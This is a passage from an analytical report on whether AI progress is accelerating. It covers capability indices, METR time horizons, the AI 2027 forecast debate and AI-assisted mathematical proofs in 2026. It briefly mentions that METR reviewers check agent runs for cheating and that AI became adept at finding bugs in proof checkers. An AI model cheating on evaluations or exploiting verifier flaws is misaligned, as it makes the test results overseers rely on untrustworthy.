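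AI agents have improved at work that only people can judge. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. The best AI agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the test came out in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 later met it on 15.8%, partly because of better software around the model. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 reports 41.3%. These are large gains outside mathematics and programming contests, but there are no comparable scores from before 2024, so they can't show whether the pace changed then.

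High scores on the index also overstate what models can do in an ordinary job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares task lengths estimated from the index with internal figures from two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

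If practical ability always lagged the index by a factor of 33, it would still double just as often. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, which would mean that practical ability is growing more slowly than the index.

### Cheap gains from a low base

Another objection is that the faster pace is real but temporary. Companies had put little computation into this kind of reinforcement learning before 2024, so they could increase it quickly. OpenAI said that it trained o3 with ten times as much computation as o1. Increases like that can't continue for long. If reinforcement learning takes up 1% of a company's training computation, two tenfold increases make it as large as the whole original budget. After that, it can grow only about as fast as the supply of chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since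 2024, far slower than tenfold in a few months.

If this is right, progress should eventually fall back towards its old rate, and the faster period will look in hindsight like a drawn-out level shift. There is no sign of a slowdown so far. The reasoning-model line has held for over two years, longer than one might expect from a quick surge of spending, and the latest record is above it. But the line doesn't explain why progress has been steady, so it can't be used to predict when the gains from this method will run out.

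AI doing AI research can't have caused the speedup in 2024, because it came well over a year before AI systems were writing much of the companies' code. People found a new training method and paid for the computers to use it. AI may contribute much more now, and it could keep the trend going as the easy gains run out, but the index would show the same straight line whether the gains came mainly from people or from AI.

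### No natural unit of capability

All these comparisons assume that a point on the index always represents the same amount of improvement. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that it doesn't. Test scores can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. The steps on the index look equal only because its designers chose a logistic curve to convert percentages into points, much as psychologists chose to space IQ scores along a bell curve.

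Ho and colleagues found that the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was perhaps twice as large as the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, even though many people were more impressed by the earlier advance. They suggest that many small releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have hidden the size of the change, or that the estimates for old models are unreliable. Lewis explains the mismatch by saying that the index never measured how impressive models are.

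Lewis's more specific criticism is that the apparent acceleration in 2024 could come partly from the decision to "start giving reasoning tests to the reasoning models". Many new tests appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Reasoning models are strongest in these areas, so adding the tests shifts the meaning of "general capability" in their favour. The newer tests also distinguish more sharply between models, with values of α about 1.5 times as high on average.

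The other measures may not provide independent confirmation. METR's time horizons also combine an easier set of tasks with a harder one, and the pace seems to change at about the point where the measure shifts from the easier set to the harder one. The mathematics index relies mostly on recent tests. WeirdML is a single test and the only measure without a break. Lewis admits that this evidence is far from conclusive, because a genuine acceleration would have produced the same pattern.

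The jump of late 2024 holds up fairly well against this criticism because it appeared on individual tests that stayed the same, such as GPQA and the first ARC-AGI, so no statistical model was needed to combine different tests. The steeper slope since then is harder to defend, because no single test has stayed informative long enough.

### What a change of scale can do

A straight line on one scale can be an exponential on another. Suppose the index rises steadily, so that C = a + bt. If someone decides that "true" capability is eᶜ, it equals eᵃ⁺ᵇᵗ and doubles at regular intervals. Ho and colleagues use this kind of conversion to get from capability to time horizon, and Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that the time horizon doubles with about every 5 points on the index. Lewis compares Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6, whose time horizons were 293 and 719 minutes. The upgrade added 5 points on the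 index, but in minutes it was a bigger advance than all of AI's progress up to Opus 4.5.

No such conversion can produce an infinity at a finite date, as long as it gives every finite score a finite value and ranks models in the same order. If the index follows a straight line, its value on any date T is finite, so the converted value is finite too. All earlier scores are lower, and so are their converted values, which means the converted curve can't go to infinity as T approaches. The same argument applies if the index grows exponentially.

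Choosing a scale that becomes infinite at some score can artificially make the trend look like a singularity. For example, 1/(200 − C), where C is the index, grows without limit as C approaches 200, which the reasoning-model line would reach in early 2029. But this happens only because the scale treats a score of 200 as infinitely good. Nothing unusual would happen to the index itself at 200, just as nothing did at 150.

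Taking the logarithm doesn't remove a real infinity either. The logarithm of 1/(T − t) rises more slowly than the original, but it still grows without limit as t approaches T. Only a scale with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test, can hide the divergence.

The choice between points and hours therefore doesn't affect whether there is a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. It does affect whether there is one in the looser sense of growth that keeps speeding up, since the same models can improve at a steady pace in points and at an ever faster pace in hours. But forecasters have to infer an infinity from the curve so far, and its shape changes with the scale.

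## The length of tasks AI can finish: exponential growth or faster

Hours of human work are a more natural unit than points on an index. METR uses them to measure an AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. METR's first chart, from March 2025, showed the horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019. It now doubles in less than four months. If that pace holds, AI agents will take about two years to progress from 16-hour tasks to tasks that take a person a working year. If the doubling time keeps falling, they will get there sooner, and the curve will head towards infinity.

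### How METR measures a time horizon

The procedure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has four steps:

1. METR pays skilled people to do each task as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. Most tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results. For some tasks METR has only an estimate of the human time.
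2. An AI agent attempts every task six times, or about eight times in the original study, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%.

In symbols, the curve is

chance of success = σ(β · log₂(h / t))

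Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a page of short posts on the forum LessWrong, reported that GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These figures imply a β of about 0.56. The resulting curve gives GPT-5 a 98% chance of finishing a one-minute task and a 26% chance of finishing an eight-hour one.

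These are averages over very uneven results. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not by how long the AI works alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. The human times are for newcomers to a project, such as freelancers, and someone who already knew the project would often be quicker.

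The estimates are also imprecise. METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One reason is that few long tasks have reliable completion times. When METR (2026) enlarged its test in January, people had timed only 5 of its 31 long tasks.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28–47%. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that stretches all the human times by the same factor raises every model's horizon by the same factor.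 The analysis could not rule out a bias that grows with task length, which might arise if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people.

### From seven months to less than four

The speedup was visible by the summer of 2025. Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated a doubling time of about 210 days over the whole history, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) also noted that progress that year had come without any very large jumps, despite much bigger training runs. He had thought a horizon of eight hours was possible by August, but GPT-5 reached just over two hours.

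METR's newest measurements, published on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a factor of 3.3 if it doubled every seven months.

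Forecasters who relied on the older trend guessed too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours, and she had added a little in case progress had sped up. By early March she conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast looked much too conservative. A working week is 40 hours, so models reached her 80th percentile more than a month before the year ended. Doubling Opus 4.5's five-hour horizon every four months would have given her a forecast of about 47 hours.

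Some of the speedup in 2024 may come from using human time to measure how hard tasks are for AI. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models crossed the easier range in 2023 and 2024, when their horizons would have risen quickly even with steady progress. But METR's assumption roughly holds outside that range, so Fithian's correction can't explain the fast doublings since 2025.

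The successive estimates of 210, 185, 135 and about 110 days are weak evidence that the doubling time keeps shrinking, because they cover overlapping periods and METR changed its tasks between estimates. A single drop from seven months to about four, combined with noise, would produce similar numbers.

### Why each doubling might be easier than the last

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. One of the models behind its dates assigned a probability of somewhat less than 50% to each doubling of the time horizon taking 10% less time than the one before.

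The argument for faster-than-exponential growth is that general skills carry over to longer tasks. Someone who can run a one-month project can usually run a two-month one, because both require planning, keeping track of what has been done, and noticing mistakes. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd says many people expect METR's measure to become superexponential for this reason.

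Error correction shows how that could happen. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of ruining its work in each hour. Its chance of finishing a task falls to half when the task takes about 13.5 hours. If the hourly risk drops to 1%, this horizon rises to about 69 hours. If the agent learns to find and repair nearly all its mistakes, including old ones, its success rate may never fall to half, however long the task. The same modest gain in skill can therefore extend a long horizon far more than a short one.

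The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours and a first doubling that takes 3.5 months. A working year is 2,000 hours, 125 times as long, so reaching it takes just under seven doublings.

| Horizon | Months needed, steady doublings | Months needed, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 32 hours | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 128 hours | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| A working year | 24 | 18 |
| 100 working years | 48 | 27 |
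| Infinite | Never | 35 |

A model with a 16-hour horizon came out in April 2026. From there, the exponential curve reaches a working year in April 2028, and the curve with shrinking doubling times reaches it in October 2027. The shrinking doubling times make only six months' difference at that point, but a much bigger difference soon afterwards.

### The case against the AI 2027 curve

A computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the forecast in June 2025. Titotal's main objection was that the forecasters had chosen the accelerating curve for conceptual reasons, without showing that it fitted the data better than a plain exponential. METR had compared exponential and hyperbolic curves for models released between 2019 and March 2025, and found that the exponential fitted much better.

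The critique also argued that the assumption largely determined the date. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, all the doublings together take ten times as long as the first. With a first doubling of four months, the curve becomes infinite after 40 months, whether AI can now do one-hour tasks or only one-second tasks. It takes 27 months to get from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working year, and 36 months to get there from one-second tasks. Starting with tasks 3,600 times shorter therefore delays the result by only nine months. If every doubling took four months, the delay would be nearly four years.

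Early results fell short of *AI 2027*'s accelerating line. A commenter on tdo's post pointed out that the line had an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, nearly ten times GPT-5's 25 minutes. By Todd's figures, Claude Opus 4.6 could do one-hour tasks with 80% reliability in February 2026. A slower accelerating curve could still be right.

Another objection is that skills may not carry over so easily. A commenter on Todd's article used to think they did, but changed his mind after thinking about junior programmers. A junior who can build a major feature over several weeks is not necessarily as good as a senior colleague at guiding a million-line project for years. Long projects may need skills that short ones never teach, such as deciding what to build, and this could make later doublings harder.

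Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted some of titotal's corrections and revised the model, but he defended the shape of the curve. An AI as good as human experts at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, in the sense that there is no length at which it falls behind them. A plain exponential never reaches infinity, so anyone who expects such an AI at some date should expect the curve to bend upward before then.

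This reply gives a good reason to expect a bend at some point, but no reason to expect it in 2025 or to set it at 10% per doubling, so the critics were right that the result depended heavily on the assumption. The reply also makes an infinite horizon less dramatic than it sounds, because an AI would reach one by matching human experts, even without any speedup in research. Since the horizon can become infinite at a finite level of skill, an upward bend in it would not by itself show that AI was improving faster.

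*AI 2027*'s supporters can point out that people also fail more often on long tasks. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares how quickly AI and human success rates fall as tasks get longer. Earlier models' success rates fell faster than people's, but Claude 4.5's fell at about the same rate. If a horizon is the task length at which AI falls behind people, these nearly parallel curves put Claude 4.5's at more than 800,000 years. That figure is useless as a forecast, since the people in METR's tests attempted nothing remotely that long. But the similar slopes support the idea that long tasks pose no special difficulty for AI, at least over the range METR tested.

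The newest data fit both a steady exponential and an accelerating one. Going from GPT-5's task length to a working week takes a little over four doublings. At a steady 3.6 months each, starting in August 2025, they would take 14.9 months and end in early November 2026. If the doubling time instead started at 4.4 months, Greenblatt's estimate for 2025, and fell by 10% with each doubling, they would take 15.5 months and end in late November. The current doubling time would be 3.6 months on the first curve and about 2.8 on the second. Statistical fits haven't settled the matter either. In the newsletter *AGI Progress Journal*, akimakimov fitted several curves to data on 13 record-setting models. A plain exponential fitted to the models since 2024, an S-curve and an accelerating exponential each explained about 98% of the variation.

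### The jump to Claude Mythos Preview

In spring 2026 many people thought the upward bend had begun. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, two months after Opus 4.6. With Mythos, scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI rose as much in those two months as they had previously risen in six. Todd estimated from that gain that Mythos had a time horizon of about 40 hours, longer than any task in METR's test.

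METR tested an early version and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) had already described the test as nearly saturated, meaning the best models succeeded on most of it. The last column of the table below starts from GPT-5 and doubles every four months.

| Model | Released or announced | Horizon (hours) | 95% interval | Steady trend |
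|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 | – | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 | 1.8 to 20 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 | 5.3 to 66 | 6.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 | 8.5 to 55 | 9.1 |

If Mythos Preview's time horizon was 16 hours, it was a little over three months ahead of this trend. At 55 hours it would have been more than ten months ahead, and at 8.5 hours slightly behind. Even the largest of these leads is far too small to count as a discontinuity. Opus 4.6 was already about as far ahead as Mythos Preview, so if there was a jump on METR's test, it came before the model that people were excited about.

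One of several explanations offered at the time was a larger training run. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's earlier models, and Todd took this as a sign that it was about five times as large. A company can build an unusually large model ahead of its usual schedule, but it can't then keep increasing the size at the same rate, so this explanation predicts a level shift.

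Another was that the choice of tests accounted for some of the gain. Anthropic's index probably contains more programming and agent tasks than Epoch AI's, and a company may tune its models to the tests it uses every day. Outsiders who converted the result to Epoch AI's scale got a score of about 161 or slightly less, close to the existing trend. This is not independent evidence that the jump was confined to Anthropic's tests, because, as a commenter told Todd, the outsiders used Anthropic's own scores for the conversion. METR's tasks are a better check, because they are private and a separate organisation runs them, but the interval is too wide to settle the question.

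Todd also considered a fluke, or Anthropic simply catching up after lagging behind on the ECI.

The remaining explanations involve true acceleration. Mythos Preview may have learned general skills that carry over to longer tasks, as the *AI 2027* argument predicts, or AI may already have been speeding up Anthropic's research. To explain the whole jump, AI would have had to make research go about three times as fast. Todd put the actual speedup from the previous generation of models at about 1.2 times. Anthropic said the gains it could identify came from human researchers working without significant help from AI.

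### What later models showed

The next public models suggest that Mythos Preview's jump came from its larger training run. Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, a smaller model that returned to the old trend on Anthropic's own index. A better training method or a general speedup in research should have helped Opus 4.7 too, though nine days left little time for Mythos Preview to contribute to the smaller model's development.

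In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not find an upper limit to its ability. But METR judged the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend capability advancement". This could mean that Mythos 5 was back on the old trend line, or that it was a normal step up from Mythos Preview and kept the same lead over that line. If doubling times were shrinking quickly, one would expect the lead to have grown.

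The working-week figure from November also suggests that Mythos Preview had been somewhat ahead of the trend, which then caught up. The figure is only 1.3 doublings above 16 hours. At the current pace, that increase should take less than five months, but Mythos Preview was seven months old by November. The comparison is loose because METR had changed its tasks and GPT-6 Astra was not necessarily the best model available.

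By autumn there were new signs of acceleration. METR (2026) wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2 was "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", mainly because of its result on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model, also scored well above its trend line on the ECI. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of scores on Anthropic's index and found that the scores fit well with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. That chart includes unreleased models, and METR estimates their pace at roughly twice the earlier one, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

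A larger training run probably explains most of the jump in April, and the case for a lasting acceleration depends mainly on models that came months later. The public evidence suggests Todd was right to wait when he said in spring that one model could barely move the best estimate of the trend, and that the next one or two large releases would matter more.

### Long tasks and messy tasks

Most of the tasks used to measure these horizons are verifiable, so the trend may not apply to all work, though people often assume it does. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons at any given date differ greatly between fields. It also found that agents do worse on messy tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it.

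The November update therefore included some tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, AI models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing a good test is a normal part of AI research, so this failure matters more for an intelligence explosion than another doubling on programming tasks would. But METR has no long record of such scores, so nobody can say whether judgment is improving slowly or has only recently begun to improve.

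Companies' records of their own research also suggest much shorter horizons. Naam estimates from the ECI that the best model on 1 September 2026 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's kind of task. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When he compares the same models, the original *AI 2027* curve overshoots the companies' figures by factors of 111 and 114, and his ECI estimates overshoot them by factors of 33 and 41. These ratios show that a horizon of a working week on a test is a poor guide to how long a researcher can leave an AI alone with a real project. They can't show that METR's measurements are wrong, because the tasks and the way people judge success both differ.

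## The mathematical results of 2026

AI contributed little to research mathematics before 2026. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known answer to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, said an expert might have got any one of these results in a few months. In January 2026, Daniel Litt still rated the best models at about the level of a contest problem, but by late November AI had helped to settle the most famous open problem in mathematics.

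### From May to November

The first big result came in May, when an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. He had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The best known arrangements gave a number growing only slightly faster than n, and Erdős believed that no arrangement could do much better. The model found arrangements in which the number grows like n raised to a fixed power above 1. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the company found the disproof while evaluating the model.

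More results followed in July, according to Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. On July 10, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a publicly available model, proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a 50-year-old problem about networks. Its user had told it to work for at least eight hours, and it finished in one. On July 20, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced that Claude Fable, working alone, had disproved the Jacobian conjecture of 1939, which concerns maps that move points by polynomial formulas. The conjecture held that if such a map changes all volumes by the same factor, another polynomial map can reverse it. Fable found a map that meets this condition but sends different points to the same place, so it can't be reversed. Two more conjectures, 30 and 153 years old, were settled before the end of the month.

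| Date in 2026 | Result | AI system | What people supplied | Form of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Unit distance conjecture is false | Unreleased OpenAI model | The problem | Mathematicians read the proof |
| 20 July | Jacobian conjecture is false | Claude Fable | The problem | Direct calculation |
| 1 August | Ten results on old problems | Early version of OpenAI's Astra | The problems, and help with writing up | Lean |
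| 8 September | Navier–Stokes flow can break down under an outside force | 10,000 agents running an unreleased OpenAI model | The general approach | Lean |
| 6 October | 372 papers | OpenAI models | Usually a single prompt | Lean, for some |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis is true | Unreleased Claude model | A plan and weeks of guidance | Lean |
| 23 November | VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic and OpenAI models | – | Lean |

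The cost of computation varied enormously. OpenAI estimated that the text its model generated to find the ten August solutions would have cost customers about $2,000 (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). The Navier–Stokes proof took at least $15 million of computation, according to Aaronson.

The October release was the largest. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) picks out several papers from his own field, theoretical computer science. One proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no fast method can beat the approximations we already have (assuming, as nearly everyone does, that P ≠ NP). Another shows that a computer with very little memory gains nothing essential from making random choices. A third gives a method for multiplying large numbers slightly faster than a limit that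 had stood since the 1960s. In group theory, Xiaolei Wu found almost all the field's major open problems on OpenAI's list, about a year earlier than Wu had expected (Proofs and Prompts, *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions*, 2026).

The work was less sudden than its release made it look. The five preprints Aaronson links to are dated from 23 September to 5 October, so OpenAI had some of the results almost two weeks before it published them.

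In November, two companies proved the same theorem on the same day. It concerns the permanent, a close relative of the determinant. For a 2×2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n×n matrix both are sums of n! products, but half of the products in the determinant have a minus sign. The minus signs allow shortcuts, so a computer can find the determinant in about n³ steps. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that the permanent allows no comparable shortcut, and this is the statement VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the new lower bounds on the number of additions and multiplications:

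- Anthropic: exp(c·(log n)^(4/3))
- OpenAI: exp(c·(log n)^(5/4))

Here c is a positive constant. Both bounds eventually exceed every polynomial nᵏ, because nᵏ equals exp(k·log n). They stay far below 2ⁿ, which is roughly what the best known method needs. The result is closely related to P ≠ NP, the central open problem of computer science, and it raised Aaronson's confidence in P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%.

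### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite somewhere within a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI had 10,000 autonomous agents work on the problem, and that they found a flow that does not stay smooth. The 166-page solution covers only fluids with a smooth outside force acting on them.

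Aaronson writes that all sides agree the work built on methods that two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had pioneered in recent years. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had also been making progress on the problem, and Buckmaster's account of what he and Alpöge contributed to the solution differs substantially from OpenAI's.

On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a proof without the outside force, again with heavy use of AI. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that it follows one of the routes experts had expected to work:

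1. A computer searches for an approximate flow that keeps repeating its own pattern at smaller and smaller scales.
2. The proof then shows that an exact solution of the equations lies close to the approximate one.

Such a flow breaks down because smaller patterns run faster. Under these equations, a pattern half the size has twice the speed and lasts a quarter as long. If the first repetition takes one second, the next takes a quarter of a second, then a sixteenth, and infinitely many repetitions fit into one and a third seconds. AI seems to have made this existing strategy work where earlier attempts had failed.

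### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If each whole number x above 2 were prime with probability 1/ln x, there would be about 78,630 primes below a million on average. There are actually 78,498, so the estimate is off by about 130. The hypothesis is that the error in estimating the primes below any number never grows much faster than the square root of that number, which is 1,000 for a million. Equivalently, the important zeros of the zeta function all lie on one vertical line.

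AI had made two partial advances before the full proof. In August, Claude raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic wrote that it did not expect the same techniques to prove the whole hypothesis. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that by October AI had also shown that no zero lies more than 3/8 from the line. Before that, mathematicians could rule out only distances of 1/2 or more.

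Alpöge started from the work of Sergei Stepanov, who had proved a version of the hypothesis in a simpler setting where polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's method uses a polynomial with a repeated zero at every point on a curve to bound the number of points. For example, a polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a 50-fold zero at each point, there are at most 20 points. Repeated zeros can be detected by differentiating the polynomial, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

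The plan came from Alpöge, who saw how to combine two ideas in a toy version of the problem and guided Claude to a setting where the same combination might work. Claude then proposed replacing the repeated zeros with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift would replace one repeat, so a sum over numbers up to X would need about √X lifts. Alpöge says this suggestion is enough to make mathematicians fall out of their chairs. Claude also handled much of the theory of these functions, in which Alpöge says he has little mastery.

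The main work took about six weeks. A timeline that Claude compiled dates the first step to 6 October, and Alpöge had the proof late on the Sunday before he announced it. He also recognised one of OpenAI's published arguments as Stepanov's method without the repeated zeros, so one company's AI results may have helped with the next company's.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the finished argument into three steps:

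1. Chains of theta lifts and other tools from number theory give an upper limit on certain sums over primes. The limit holds throughout a range from Y to Y^(3/2), for values of Y as large as one likes.
2. A zero to the right of the line would push those sums over the limit somewhere in such a range, so there are no zeros to the right.
3. The zeta function is symmetric about the line, so there are none to the left either.

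Nearly all the difficulty is in step 1. The argument ran to more than 250,000 pages when written out in words. Alpöge thought it would be inappropriate to publish that, and released only the Lean code, which is 17 million lines long.

The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Volunteers had checked that the formal statement matches the hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accept it. Having several checkers helped because AI had become very good at finding bugs in them. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes how a series of these bugs led him to write a checker that comes with a proof of its own reliability.

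Mathematicians therefore knew that the hypothesis was true before they knew why. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page guide written with three AI systems, reduces the argument to thirteen statements in classical terms. It does not prove any of them outright. But a shortened version of the Lean proof was available by 25 November, so AI may speed up the explaining too.

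The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, emphasises Alpöge's part and concludes that current AI could not have found the proof on its own. That is plausible for this proof but doesn't hold for the year's results in general. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a report that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

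### Was it a jump?

Claude's result on the zeta zeros was a jump in mathematics, and the long record of earlier results lets us measure it in years of progress. Norman Levinson raised the proven share of zeros on the critical line to just over a third in 1974, and Brian Conrey raised it to about 40.9% in 1989. It had reached only 41.6% when Claude added 25.6 percentage points. That gain would have taken about 160 years at the average pace since 1974, and more than a thousand at the pace since 1989. Both figures exceed AI Impacts' hundred-year threshold for a large discontinuity.

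AI's own test scores look much smoother. The natural scale for them is log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of problems solved. On this scale the logistic model of ability becomes a straight line. The FrontierMath scores given earlier convert as follows:

| Model | Date | Score | Log-odds | Rise per month since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (preview) | September 2024 | under 2% | below −3.9 | – |
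| o3 | April 2025 | about 10% | −2.2 | at least 0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 87% | 1.9 | 0.29 |

Three scores on slightly different sets of problems can't rule out some acceleration, and all three predate most of the year's results. But they show no leap when old conjectures began to be resolved.

The two trends are compatible. The record for zeta zeros reflected only human work until AI overtook people, much as the transatlantic speed record reflected only ships until an aeroplane could make the crossing.

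Other series are less informative. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes a February test in which an internal model attempted ten research problems in specialised fields. Leading experts set the problems, at least two of which had been open for years before the experts solved them. A single test of ten problems can show the model's level of ability but not a trend, and judging the attempts required expert reviewers.

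Monthly counts of solved Erdős problems have a different weakness. They depend on which problems people try and how hard they try, because the hundreds Erdős left vary widely in difficulty. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus attempted 353 and solved nine, or about 2.5%. Another company announced ten solutions, but mathematicians pointed out that all ten had already been published.

The ages of the problems show no trend. The conjectures resolved between May and the end of July were 80, 50, 87, 30 and 153 years old, in that order. A 1947 question about the six-dimensional sphere, which Kakaes describes in *Transformation*, followed in August. An influential 1996 paper had answered it incorrectly. The 153-year-old problem was nearly as old as the Riemann hypothesis, which was 167, but it was far less famous, and presumably far fewer people had worked on it.

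Forecasters were surprised. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that, one week before the proof appeared, they still expected it in 2035. As with the Olympiad, their surprise is weak evidence that AI improved abruptly.

### How steady progress can produce a flood

Suppose AI improves steadily, so that its log-odds of solving a particular problem rise by 0.4 a month. The log-odds on FrontierMath have risen more slowly, but its score is an average over easy and hard problems, which moves more slowly than the odds on each one. The last column below is for a hypothetical company that tries 1,000 equally hard problems.

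| Month | Log-odds | Chance of solving one problem | Solved out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.6 | 1% | 10 |
| 3 | −3.4 | 3% | 32 |
| 6 | −2.2 | 10% | 100 |
| 9 | −1.0 | 27% | 270 |
| 12 | 0.2 | 55% | 551 |
| 15 | 1.4 | 80% | 803 |

The chance passes 50% after eleven and a half months. Ability rises by the same amount every month, but in the early months the number of solutions grows by nearly half each month, so someone who counted only solutions would see exponential growth.

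An AI system that passes the limit of human ability may also solve many open problems at around the same time. People have already solved the ones that were easy for them, so the remaining problems start at about that limit, and many are probably just beyond it.

Automatic checking brings the flood forward. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then N independent attempts include at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For 10,000 attempts this gives:

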